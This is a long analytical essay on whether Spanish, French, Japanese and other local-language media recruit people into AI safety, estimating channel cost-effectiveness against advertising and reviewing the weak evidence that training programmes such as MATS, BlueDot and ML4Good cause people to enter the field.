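Spanish speakers have more to choose from. *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net* describes an online library in Spanish, inspired partly by LessWrong and the EA Forum. The library also publishes its articles as audio on Apple Podcasts and Spotify. One of Argentina's best-known voice actors reads Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", and AI voices read most of the other articles. People who follow this feed are using Spanish media, but many of the ideas come from the English-speaking community. They might tick "podcast" on an application form, and someone reading the form couldn't tell from that answer that the podcast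 was a translation.

A group of students wrote *AI safety guide for true beginners by true begginers* in Spanish and posted it on LessWrong, so a reader could use the English forum without reading any English.

English becomes very hard to avoid when people apply to programmes. *ML4Good Summer 2026 Bootcamps* (2026) announces three camps in France and one in Britain, all taught in English. ML4Good's April 2025 camp in Colombia, for people living in Latin America, was also in English. Applicants need English even before they arrive, because ML4Good interviews about 40 people for each 20-person camp and asks participants to prepare for 10 to 20 hours.

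ML4Good has tried to make its application form less of an obstacle. In 2025 it told applicants not to worry about typos or grammatical errors because it cared much more about substance than style, and in 2026 it invited them to answer in bullet points. But it warned that it would reject applications with AI-written content. A Spanish speaker who writes answers in Spanish and has a chatbot translate them into English might reasonably wonder whether this rule applies.

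News of openings also spreads mainly in English. ML4Good announces its camps on the forums, and *ML4Good Spring 2026 Bootcamps* calls referrals one of the most useful ways effective altruists can help. Members of a French Discord server can hear about a camp there, but usually only because someone passes on the news from an English source.

Some new researchers publish on the forums after training. Among the 72 alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, a LessWrong post was the most common type of publication, at 45%. No newer figure is known. This figure doesn't measure how the alumni found the field, and they could include someone who first heard of AI risk from a French YouTuber.

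### Three hypotheses

Local media could relate to the forums in three ways, and each would leave a different trace in entrants' histories.

| Hypothesis | Order in which entrants would use sources | If the local media had not existed |
|---|---|---|
| Local media replace the forums | Local media throughout, with little use of the forums even after training | Many would not have entered |
| Local media lead people to the forums | Local media first, English sources months or years later | Some would have entered later or not at all |
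| Entrants were reading English all along | English sources first, local media later or never | Nearly all would have entered anyway |

The idea that local-language sources replace English ones fits the early stages in a few languages but fits research jobs badly. Russian speakers can take a course with Monoid and discuss it on Telegram. In early 2026, Spanish speakers could join the ENAIS course, which covered AI capabilities, risks, strategies and governance entirely in Spanish. But neither course leads to a large research fellowship in the same language. None of the bootcamp participants describes relying on local sources instead of English ones, though most don't say where they started.

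Local media could replace the forums for an entrant without replacing English. Someone could go from a French video to BlueDot without ever opening LessWrong, but BlueDot's courses are in English, as are research papers and the 80,000 Hours job board.

Nine people told the EA Survey that they had discovered effective altruism through Monsieur Phi or Science4All. This is the best evidence that local media can lead people to the English forums, though none of the nine is known to have gone into AI safety.

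A student in Japan reported that most fellow students understood too little English to read the literature on AI safety, but that a supervisor had been finding articles about it through Japanese websites. The professors knew English, so a Japanese article could lead them to English work that many of their students could not have read.

German speakers' experience shows another way the route can fail. A reply to Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018) describes how two introductory books were translated into German while most of the advanced material stayed in English. The press then kept treating effective altruism as a matter of giving to charity, and the organisers found this hard to correct. Similarly, people who only ever see French videos about AI risk could learn that AI may be dangerous without learning that people are paid to study the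 problem.

Several people who translated material came to believe that anyone interested in it was already reading it in English. One volunteer spent more than a year translating Yudkowsky's essays into Slovak and saw no effect. Friends had warned that anyone seriously interested would already be reading the originals, and the few Slovaks who came to meetups had indeed found the community online in English. A member of the Brazilian effective altruism community similarly observed that most Brazilians in the movement had discovered it through the original sources, often while studying abroad. Perret likewise found LessWrong through an English-language novel.

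The Slovak volunteer knew of only about five interested people in the country, so the translation had a tiny potential audience. Both observers were also judging by people they had met, whom the English-speaking community had already reached. They would not have known about a reader who enjoyed the Slovak essays at home and never came to a meetup.

According to the Brazilian account, the Portuguese material helped people connect with each other after they discovered the movement in English, a role that none of the three hypotheses quite covers. Local media could therefore keep some people from leaving AI safety even if they introduce few people to it. A chat group seems better suited to this than a video because its members can get to know one another.

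Entrants can also create local media. *AI safety briefing in PT and ES* presents a daily news digest in Portuguese and Spanish, which its creator built just after finishing an ML4Good bootcamp. Perret and Redondo also began making or planning material in their own languages after learning about the subject in English. A country with many entrants will therefore tend to have more local media, even if those media have never recruited anyone. Anyone who compares countries should check whether the entrants or the media came first.

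The answer probably differs by country. Many computer science students in the Netherlands or Scandinavia read English easily, so they are likely to find the English material without local media. France has popular channels in French and many students who can also read English, so it is the most promising place to look for people who found the forums through local media. In Japan, weaker English may keep many people from reaching the forums. Programmes could test this by asking applicants what year they found each source and what language it was in, because the second and third hypotheses differ mainly in which source came first.

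### The people whom surveys cannot reach

Programmes that teach in English survey only people who can manage it, so their figures probably understate how much interest local media create. A simple formula shows how large the error could be. Let s be the share of seriously interested people who started with local media. Let a be the fraction of these people who know enough English to continue, and b the same fraction among people who started with an English source. If the two groups are otherwise equally likely to apply, the share of applicants who started with local media is

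s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b).

Suppose that 200 people in Colombia become seriously interested in AI safety, half through Spanish-language media and half through English sources. If 40 of the first group and 90 of the second know enough English to attend a camp, Spanish-language media account for 31% of the 130 potential applicants, although they interested half of the original 200. The other 70 people, 60 of whom started in Spanish, don't appear in the data.

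With the same numbers, if 10% of applicants said that they had started with Spanish media, the true share among interested people would be 20%. The bias would halve the reported share, but a dominant effect would still be visible. These fractions are invented, and the correction would be larger if very few people in the Spanish audience knew English.

An organiser choosing where to advertise an English-language camp can use the 31% figure despite the bias, because the other 70 people couldn't attend. The bias does matter to an organiser considering a camp in Spanish, who needs to know about those 70 people.

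Nobody appears to have counted how many entrants rely on local media and how many on English forums. In *How Do Language Barriers in EA Conferences Hinder Global Collaboration*, a forum member asked whether anyone had measured the language bottleneck by surveying non-English participants or analysing who writes on the forums. No resulting figures are known.

Organisers and entrants describe the language barrier, but most of them got past it. *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports that everyone at the event spoke English, with varying degrees of comfort. The organisers concluded that they should have used less technical language, slower speakers and slides with Japanese translations. People who spoke no English had presumably stayed away, so the postmortem covers only the difficulties of those who could take part.

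A former editor in Russian-language media gives the fullest description in *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*. After fifteen years in that career, the editor found that English was only one obstacle, along with money, unfamiliar credentials and a lack of contacts. The lack of contacts was the hardest to overcome, because newcomers can study alone but can't introduce themselves to people they have never heard of. If this is typical, translating a textbook would remove the language barrier but wouldn't solve the harder problem of finding contacts.

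The editor also distinguishes knowing English from knowing how people in AI safety argue. Forum readers expect writers to state how confident they are and spell out their assumptions, so someone trained to show authority by summing up a subject smoothly may look like a careless thinker to them. A co-director of EA Switzerland, who is from France, argues in *The privilege of native English speakers* that people are also unconsciously biased against non-native speakers. The co-director was scared to raise this in front of a largely native-speaking audience, but many of the non-native speakers there related to it.

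These are personal accounts, and the editor points out that they are not a survey. A group such as AI Safety Colombia could collect better evidence by posting a short questionnaire in Spanish in its WhatsApp group after each application deadline. It could ask members whether they had thought about applying, whether they had applied, and whether English was a reason not to. This would still miss people outside the group, but it would reach some whom no programme has surveyed.

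### The case for English

Researchers need to read each other's work, and nearly all of the work on AI safety is in English. CeSIA described existing courses as relying on a patchwork of blog posts and research papers when it sought money on Manifund for its textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. A group that wanted to teach in Polish would have to translate dozens of pieces and keep replacing them as the field moved on. Todd, writing about effective altruism, warned that translators often work from outdated English texts.

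The *AI Safety Atlas* (2025) makes the material less scattered, but readers still need English. Although a French organisation produced the book, its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, last updated in July 2026, lists English as the only language.

A shared language also lets students from small countries take courses together. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists one AI Safety Collab round with 236 participants in more than 30 countries, an average of fewer than eight per country. Few of those countries could have filled a course of their own, and even fewer could have found enough teachers.

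Mentors and employers matter even more. A researcher who trained only in Spanish would have trouble working with a MATS mentor in Berkeley or showing their results to a likely employer. This is strong evidence that researchers need English eventually, but it doesn't show that they need it in their first month, when they are still deciding whether they care about the subject.

### The case for local-language routes

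People can make that decision more easily in a language they read without effort. In a reply to Todd, a commenter who knew a number of small-group leaders wrote that the leaders wanted texts in their own languages to share with members rather than to publish for a mass audience. Groups that lacked such texts had to struggle through English or go without written material.

Todd was less hostile to local routes than the title suggests. Todd recommended starting with conversations among a few people who know the local culture, building a community of around 100 people, and only then producing written material and testing it on that community. Todd mainly worried about mass outreach, because a bad first impression is hard to undo. For instance, one possible Chinese translation of "existential risk" is very close to the name of a computer game. On this view, a Discord server is a better first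 step than a video for millions of viewers.

Some jobs also require the local language. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* reports that many Japanese decision-makers are willing to learn about AI risk but don't have enough material in Japanese. Writing that material and briefing those officials requires Japanese. People who want to work on national policy may therefore get more from local media than future interpretability researchers do.

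The Japanese community is also the best example of what a local scene can do. It has held about 80 AI safety events in a year and run the ARENA curriculum, mostly with volunteers. Its members have mixed levels of English and Japanese. The organisers say this work has brought many new people into the field, but they make the claim in a fundraising appeal and give no number.

Several groups combine English with the local language. Paperclip Minimizers, a Russian-speaking group, has run an eight-week course based on the *Atlas*, in which members could read the book in English and ask questions in Russian. This costs little because nothing has to be translated, though it requires a good discussion leader. It also gets people used to the English vocabulary before they apply to a programme, but it excludes anyone who can't read the book in English.

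The obvious test is to compare what people do after similar courses in Spanish and English. ENAIS is well placed to do this, since its network has run both. If students from the Spanish course went on to international programmes as often as those from the English course, starting in Spanish would not have held them back. If few did, ENAIS could ask whether English had stopped them. No such results are known.

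### Have machine translation and dubbing changed the balance?

By 2026, people could hear a YouTube video in a language other than the one its creator spoke. According to YouTube (2026), its automatic dubbing works in 27 languages, and in December 2025 more than six million people a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed content. The feature is on by default for eligible creators, according to Google's *Use automatic dubbing*. An English channel on AI risk can therefore gain Spanish- or Hindi-speaking viewers without its creator doing anything.

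Six million is a small part of YouTube's audience, and the figure covers every subject. YouTube's *Unlock a world of viewers with multi-language audio* reports that, for creators who upload their own dubbed tracks, an average of more than a quarter of watch time came from languages other than the video's main one. But creators who make the effort to dub probably have a large foreign audience already, and YouTube has an interest in promoting the feature. No channel on AI risk is known to have published its own figures.

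Dubbing makes the surveys harder to interpret. A viewer in Madrid who watches one of Rob Miles's videos dubbed into Spanish might tell a researcher that they learned about AI risk from "a YouTube video in Spanish". The researcher would then count an English channel's video as Spanish-language media. This is another reason for surveys to ask for the channel's name as well as the language.

Written material has become cheap to translate too. *Translating everything with LLMs* describes using Claude Sonnet 4, since surpassed by newer models, to translate a long essay about AI risk into 17 languages for about $45, or less than $3 per language. The program wrote a summary and a glossary, then used both to translate each chapter. Friends who checked the results found the Polish version quite readable and the Greek one accurate but unnatural, while a French reader called the translation a bit soulless.

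The model's most revealing mistake was translating "alignment" into Polish as *wyrównanie*, which suggests levelling a surface or settling accounts. Polish effective altruists had already debated the translation and chosen *dostosowywanie*, while Polish Wikipedia used a third word. A newcomer who searched for the machine-translated term would have had trouble finding either the Wikipedia article or the community. Newer models may choose better, but Polish speakers would still lack an agreed word. Participants at the Japanese conference also had trouble with "alignment", and felt that the usual translation made the idea of a misaligned system harder to grasp.

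In *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content*, one commenter feared that translation would garble the subtle points that people already miss in English. The person considering the translation project agreed that this would be bad for a young researcher trying to understand an article in depth, but thought translation was probably still worthwhile, especially for readers who only wanted the general idea. Machine translation is therefore more useful to the public than to future researchers, who can check the original if they read English.

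Members of AI Safety Tokyo doubted that a lack of machine translation was holding the field back in Japan. In a comment on *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*, one member pointed out that Japanese readers can already translate any page in their browsers. Offering them more machine translations might even suggest that the field didn't care enough to do better. The member thought that more human translation could help. Another wanted somebody to explain why British and American views on AI were relevant to Japan.

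If they are right, cheap translation reduces the value of local media that mostly repeat English arguments, but not the value of media that connect AI risk to local politics, companies and careers. It should also make chat groups relatively more important, because a newcomer who can read everything may still not know whom to ask.

Translation software has also made it easier to join the English-speaking community. The former editor used Claude to help translate the post about non-Anglophone entrants, and could publish it on the EA Forum for the people who design the programmes. A LessWrong commenter suggested a forum where everyone writes in their own language and reads other people's posts in translation, but had never seen one. Such a forum would let a student in Bogotá debate with researchers in Berkeley without either learning the other's language, but it wouldn't prepare the student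 for an ML4Good camp, where the teaching, group projects and dinner conversations are still in English.

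## How many recruits could a channel produce, and at what cost?

No channel on AI risk, in any language, appears to have published how many of its viewers later joined a training programme. An estimate has to start from other figures, mainly what it costs to keep people watching a video and what programmes pay to find applicants through adverts.

### The price of a minute's attention

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) was an early public attempt to compare channels by cost. Abramovitch and Chen both help give out money through Manifund, where AI safety videos are among the most popular projects, so they had an interest in the answer. Chen later co-founded the Frame Fellowship for creators, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*.

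Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They divide the total by what the videos cost, including the value of the creator's time, and subtract any income from adverts and sponsors.

Qa scores the audience. A random person from the world's population counts as 1, and people with more influence, or at a turning point in their careers, count for more. Qf scores how well a video gets its point across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles. If two minutes of a video are worth one minute of Miles, it gets 0.5. Qm scores the message from −1 to 1, depending on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. In Abramovitch's example, someone who most wants viewers to switch to a career in AI safety, and values the message "pause AI" half as much, would give a pause video 0.5. The Flares, which sends worried viewers to Pause IA, would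 then lose half its score.

For Miles's own channel, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing, on the assumption that people watch about a third of each video. Miles had been making videos for about ten years, at an assumed $100,000 a year, or $1 million in all. The quality score was 12, all of it for the audience. The result is

31.6 million × 12 ÷ $1 million ≈ 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

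Without the quality score, the figure would be about 32. Abramovitch points out that paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes of viewing per dollar.

Miles disputed the inputs in the comments on the EA Forum version, subtitled *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. The channel's actual viewing time was 46.4 million minutes. Miles's videos for another channel, Computerphile, added an estimated 75 to 97 million, and Miles's grants came to only about $300,000. Those inputs give between 4,800 and 5,700 minutes per dollar, or 13 to 15 times the original estimate. Chen thought the $1 million also covered income that Miles had given up. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they produce very different estimates for the best-known channel in the ranking.

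The audience score matters most for non-English media. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Four worked in AI safety, and Abramovitch met most of the others at a San Francisco workspace or a social event. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos, which is the closest the poll came to counting recruits. People polled in San Francisco were unlikely to name Ego or Monsieur Phi, but one of them might have scored high if Abramovitch had asked the same questions in Paris.

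Abramovitch and Chen also considered scoring audiences by income, which would have given the average American a score of about 7, but thought it might be too controversial. Scoring by income would have lowered the score of a Spanish-language channel in Latin America even if its viewers were eager to do research.

Every channel in the ranking is in English. One commenter suggested that persuading established YouTubers to cover a subject could be cheaper than running a channel, and said France had "some pretty impressive examples", but didn't name them. Scoring Ego's video would require knowing its production cost and what share of it people watched, and neither figure seems to be public.

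### Counting actions instead of minutes

Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, objected that videos have different aims. Some introduce people to AI risk, some try to get them to act, and some inform people who already work in the field. Trazzi would compare videos only with others of the same type and measure successful calls to action per view instead of viewing time.

In Trazzi's best example, Siliconversations, then a fairly obscure English-language channel, made a video asking viewers to email their political representatives. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but, as far as Trazzi could learn, far fewer emails. Trazzi attributes the difference to the smaller channel devoting its entire video to the request.

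A French creator could copy that approach to recruit people, but shouldn't expect the same rate. The video told viewers that sending the email would take 17 seconds, whereas an ML4Good bootcamp takes eight days. Trazzi also concedes that counting immediate actions may be short-sighted, because a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years.

In the EA Forum discussion, Abramovitch had already agreed that the real aim was to buy things like career changes, protests and letters to the government, and treated viewing time as an imperfect stand-in for them. Michael Dickens argued that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thought the value fell only slightly, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video lasting a minute or less. Whether channels are compared by views or by viewing time makes a large difference. When Dickens ranked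 them by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, while Miles's channel had 7.

Trazzi had a stake in the argument, since the ranking had placed that TikTok account near the bottom. The ranking gave the account 18 minutes of viewing per dollar and a quality score of 0.1. Trazzi's own data gave 160 minutes per dollar, even with Abramovitch's preferred cost figure, and Trazzi rated the quality at 1. Multiplying minutes per dollar by quality gives the account a score of 1.8 with the ranking's figures and 160 with Trazzi's, which is almost 90 times higher.

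Abramovitch and Chen replied that they wanted people to enter their own scores, and Chen hoped to build a database that anyone could correct. Better data would settle the viewing time, but not the quality scores or how many minutes of video it takes to produce one researcher. One commenter compared viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out rather than the cases of malaria it prevents.

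### AI in Context as a benchmark

AI in Context, the English-language channel that 80,000 Hours launched in July 2025, should be the best source of figures on recruits, because one of its stated aims is to cause career changes (80,000 Hours, 2025) and the organisation already tracks what happens to people who use its other services. The channel's first long video was about *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, and its second was about the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler.

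| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per view | 1.8 cents | 6.4 cents |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Clicks, sign-ups or applications | none published | none published |

The *AI 2027* video ends with a section on what to do, and its description links to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and ControlAI. Any of the three could have counted the visitors who came from the video. But the channel's team wasn't sure what it wanted viewers to do, and at the end of 2025 it still hadn't settled on a final measure of success. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that the second video had passed three million views, but again gives no figure for what viewers did next.

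The team estimated that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 as much as an hour of reading on the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the kind of people the team is looking for, and they probably pay less attention, but more of them would never have come across 80,000 Hours otherwise.

That range is too wide to guide a donor. Visitors spent about 157,000 hours on the website in 2024. At that rate, the first video did as much as three years of the website if an hour of video is worth a third of an hour of reading, but as much as eleven days if it is worth 1/300 of an hour.

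The video's estimated cost for the equivalent of one hour's reading ranges from 34 cents to $34. The team thought even the pessimistic figure compared well with other programmes, but it is almost twice the $18 per hour of engagement that 80,000 Hours spent in 2024 (about $10.4 million for 579,000 hours). The 80,000 Hours spending also covered career advice and a job board.

80,000 Hours has also paid for social media adverts and for mentions on other people's YouTube channels, spending $4.8 million on the two between 2023 and mid-2025. Its newsletter list doubled, from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. An internal analysis then suggested that the adverts weren't attracting especially promising people cheaply enough, and 80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Subscriber numbers could therefore be a misleading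 way to judge a French or Spanish channel. The comparison is indirect, because a sponsored mention lasts about a minute and an AI risk video can last half an hour.

80,000 Hours can judge its job board more easily than its videos. It knows of 142 people who found a position through the board in 2024, and thinks the true number is higher. An organisation that can count placements from its job board but not from its videos will find the job board's budget easier to defend, even if the videos did more to get people interested.

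### From four million views to six places

Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 100,000 views of a French video leads to a bootcamp application. Four million views, about what Ego's video had when CeSIA asked for funding, would then produce 40 applicants. In a typical ML4Good round, about two applicants in seven get an interview and one in seven gets a place. At those rates, about 11 of the 40 would be interviewed and six would get in.

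The assumed rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Assumed views per application | Applicants from 4 million views | Interviews | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| 1 million | 4 | 1 | fewer than 1 |

The 57 people in the top row would fill almost three bootcamps, so most of them would have to displace other applicants unless ML4Good ran more camps. In the bottom row, a video that reached millions of people would produce four applicants and probably no more than one participant, too few to notice in the totals.

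Just over half of the alumni in ML4Good's impact assessment now work in AI safety. At that rate, six participants would lead to about three people working in the field, some of them in policy or organising rather than research.

Most channels are much smaller than Ego's. At one application per 100,000 views, everything The Flares has published in about eight years would have led to 80 applications and 11 places, or between one and two places a year. The Siliconversations emails suggest that a small channel might do better if its regular viewers trust its creator.

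BlueDot's adverts give some idea of which rates are realistic. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) lists what BlueDot paid on each platform. Dividing the cost per application by the cost per view gives the number of views per application.

| Platform | Cost per click | Cost per application | Cost per accepted applicant | Showings per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 | about 10,000 |
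| Blind | £0.58 | £804.89 | no figure | about 143,000 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 | about 415,000 |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | no figure | about 3.3 million |
| DEV | £9.73 | no applications | no figure | no applications |

The rates for LinkedIn, Blind and Twitter fall within the range in the bootcamp example, and Reddit's rate is worse than the example's most pessimistic row. Reddit had the cheapest clicks but by far the most expensive applicants. View counts have the same weakness as click counts, because they include people who are just curious along with software engineers looking for a new career.

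Someone who sees a video may be more or less likely to become a recruit than someone who sees an advert. People glance at an advert for a second or two, while they may watch a video for ten minutes and remember it for years. But BlueDot's adverts asked people to apply, and BlueDot could use LinkedIn to target people with relevant jobs, whereas Ego's video reached everyone from schoolchildren to pensioners and mentioned CeSIA only in the description.

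*Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* comes closer to tracking people from something they read to an application. It describes a plea for laid-off technology workers to consider AI safety, which a former Google employee published in May 2026 and BlueDot paid to promote for 12 days. By early June, about 2,200 people had opened the accompanying guide and BlueDot had received five course applications that credited the post, or about one for every 440 people who had opened the guide.

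Those readers had already clicked on a guide to careers, so their rate could apply to viewers who follow a link from a video to a similar guide, but not to everyone who watches. At that rate, a video would produce one application per 100,000 views if about 0.44% of views led to a click on the link. If 0.1% did, four million views would produce nine applications. Nine is probably too high, because it assumes that French viewers would apply as readily as laid-off American engineers and that an eight-day camp would attract applicants as easily as an online course.

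The author also offered calls to people who responded, and received 27 requests within a day. The author had expected to discuss programmes and fellowships, but many of the first 11 calls turned into basic introductions to AI safety. The author concluded that newcomers couldn't make much use of a guide or job board without somebody to explain it. A channel that wanted more of its viewers to apply might therefore have to pay for calls as well as videos.

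### CeSIA's forecast against the price of adverts

CeSIA forecast how many views it would get by spending $36,000 to have one person advise YouTubers for six months. It estimated a 50% chance of passing 2 million views within a year of the videos' release, a 25% chance of passing 4 million, 10% for 10 million and 1% for 50 million. It did not forecast the number of applicants.

CeSIA expected an average of 3 to 4 million views, or about one cent per view, because a few of the possible outcomes are so large. The probabilities imply an average of at least 2.5 million, and more than half of that minimum comes from the one-in-ten chance of passing 10 million. In the median case, a view would cost 1.8 cents, the same as for AI in Context's first video. CeSIA compared its one-cent estimate with roughly four cents per view for the science channel Kurzgesagt, which received about $2 million a year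 from Open Philanthropy. CeSIA didn't know the exact terms of that sponsorship.

The Ego video was far cheaper for CeSIA, which had spent about 100 hours on all its work with YouTubers up to then. At $40 an hour, the rate implied by its budget, that comes to $4,000 for just over four million views, or about a tenth of a cent per view. This leaves out everything Ego spent on the video, and the video might have reached millions even without CeSIA's advice.

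Paid adverts can bring in applicants directly. In an early Hungarian trial, organisers spent $1,019 on five social media campaigns for introductory courses in effective altruism and AI safety, and got 34 applicants at about $30 each. At that price, $36,000 would bring in 1,200 applicants. If CeSIA's videos reached their median of 2 million views, they would need to produce one applicant for every 1,700 views to match the adverts. That rate is about 60 times the one in 100,000 used for the bootcamp.

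But a Hungarian "applicant" was anyone who signed up for a course, and some never came. The organisers considered about 15 of the 34 engaged and promising, which raises the cost to $68 per person. The $1,019 also covered only the adverts. Nobody recorded how long it took to set up the campaigns, whereas CeSIA's budget is almost entirely for someone's time. Finding 1,200 applicants instead of 34 would probably raise the cost per applicant, because the people most likely to respond tend to do so first.

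The trial grew into Amplify, a marketing agency (not Hear This Idea's grants programme of the same name). By late 2025 it had supported more than 40 groups, including ones in France and Madrid, and reported over 3,000 expressions of interest in the groups' courses. Its prices include staff time and overheads. One campaign, which cost about $1,700, found a successful applicant for MARS, a selective research fellowship run from Cambridge, outside the organisers' existing network.

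The table shows what each price would mean for CeSIA's $36,000, at $1.27 to the pound.

| Advert | What the money bought | Price per person | People for $36,000 | Views per person for 2 million views to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian trial | A sign-up for an introductory course | $30 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| Hungarian trial | An engaged participant | $68 | 530 | 3,800 |
| BlueDot, LinkedIn | An application to a technical course | $96 | 374 | 5,300 |
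| BlueDot, LinkedIn | An accepted applicant | $289 | 125 | 16,000 |
| Amplify, MARS | A research fellow | $1,700 | 21 | 94,000 |

Videos seem far less cost-effective than adverts for filling an introductory course, but much more competitive for finding research fellows. A French video that produced one fellow per 94,000 views would match Amplify's cost per fellow. But that cost comes from one campaign and one person, and Amplify chose to highlight it when asking for donations. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker, had declined to fund Amplify partly because it thought the cost per attendee was too high.

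At one bootcamp application per 100,000 views, the views in CeSIA's median forecast would produce 20 applicants and fill about three places, at $12,600 per place. Oliveira told Gaspar that a bootcamp costs around €30,000 on average, or €1,500 for each of its 20 participants. At that application rate, finding a participant through videos would cost several times as much as training one. At one application per 10,000 views, the cost of finding a participant would fall to about $1,260. Only one of the 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* published a full cost per outcome, so few others can be compared in this way.

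BlueDot Impact's applicants are not equivalent to those a French video would bring. BlueDot wanted experienced technology workers and thought that competition from other advertisers had raised the price of reaching them. It had stopped advertising to students, who were cheaper to reach, because it had found that undergraduates attended less, produced weaker projects and were less likely to enter the field. Many viewers of French science channels are presumably students, so an average applicant from a video might be worth less to BlueDot than one from LinkedIn. This might not be a drawback for ML4Good, which began with students.

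BlueDot also had a well-known course to advertise, and most people found it without paid adverts. Only about 15% of applicants accepted to its August 2024 governance course came through paid marketing, according to BlueDot Impact's *Learnings from advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter, Politico*. The cost of recruiting that 15% may not apply to the other participants.

Recruitment was not CeSIA's main aim, so it is also unfair to count the whole $36,000 as a recruitment cost. If a donor thought three-quarters of the money was well spent on public understanding alone, the remaining $9,000 would have to produce only 300 sign-ups, or one per 6,700 views, to match the Hungarian cost of about $30 per sign-up.

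The prices of adverts may depend on videos. BlueDot aimed its LinkedIn adverts partly at people who had already engaged with it there, since people are more likely to click on a name they know. A student who had watched Ego's video might likewise stop at an advert for an AI safety course a year later, making the advert look cheaper than it would have been without the video.

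## Has anyone shown that media cause people to enter the field?

No known study, in any language, has tested whether a video, podcast or chat group causes people to enter AI safety. Training programmes haven't established their own effects either, though these are much easier to measure. Their staff know who took part, whom they rejected and when, whereas a YouTuber has no list of viewers and no comparison group.

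### The audit of training programmes

Donors have put at least $70 million into programmes that train people for AI safety. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them, checked what 17 programmes had published about their results. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* gives these totals:

| What the programme published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
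| A response rate for the survey behind its claims about results | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on participants' own estimates. Such estimates can be badly wrong. An article on NextBillion describes an advice service for farmers whose users mostly rated it well, but a randomised trial found that it had failed to teach them better farming practices.

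People who join a programme may already have been heading for the field. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found another way in. The same argument applies to people who watch every episode of a channel about AI risk.

The effect of a video seen years earlier is even harder to assess, because so much else happens before the viewer enters the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone gave him Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he joined MATS in early 2023. Asked what had mattered most, he named people he looked up to, grants, MATS and the doners who funded Apollo,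 but not the book. His answer doesn't settle whether the book made no difference or was the reason he met those people.

### How the programmes replied

Ryan Kidd defended MATS as a way to speed people up, citing its 2024 survey, in which 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and another 14% by one to six months. Thomas-Walters answered that speed is easier to test than whether someone would ever have entered the field. MATS could record how long its fellows take to find a first role and compare that with how long it takes applicants who narrowly missed a place.

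Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, had investigated the program's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Some of the best evidence on training may therefore be private.

One commenter suggested that MATS choose randomly among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. A test of media would avoid the problem with mentors, since a creator can release a video in one language before another without rejecting anyone.

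ML4Good was not among the 17 programmes, but it compared itself with the same list. Its impact assessment gives a response rate, the full cost per outcome and the main caveats. ML4Good chose its measures of success before surveying alumni, though not before running the camps. It has no comparison group yet but aims to add one for its next cohort. If it follows up rejected applicants, it could ask them where they first heard about AI risk, at almost no extra cost.

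### BlueDot's attempt to separate its own effect

BlueDot Impact has come closest to identifying who entered the field because of a programme. It offered places on its 2022 AI alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants. The number working on AI safety rose from 18 (5%) to 123 (37%). BlueDot based the first count on CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application answers, and the second, in 2024, on online searches and a survey.

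BlueDot then reread what those 105 people had written before the course. At that point, 85 of them already wanted a career in AI safety and had at least a tentative plan, so BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. After also reading their survey answers, BlueDot concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, although its summary counts all 20.

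The main strength of this method is that nobody could rewrite their 2022 plans to fit what happened later. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and some of the 20 might have changed their plans because of it. BlueDot also used more sources in 2024 than in 2022, so it may have found work in the second count that it would have missed in the first.

BlueDot could have used the 108 applicants who received no offer as a comparison group. Suppose it had looked them up too, and found that the share working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 25%. That would suggest that the accepted group would have gained 20 of its 32 percentage points without the course. The rejected applicants were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would probably still overstate the course's effect.

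The 20 people are also the most interesting group for studying media, because something made them curious enough to apply to a course on AI alignment without planning to work on it. If that was a video, they might have needed both the video and the course to enter the field. The video's creator and BlueDot could then each fairly claim all 20, so adding their claims together would count each person twice.

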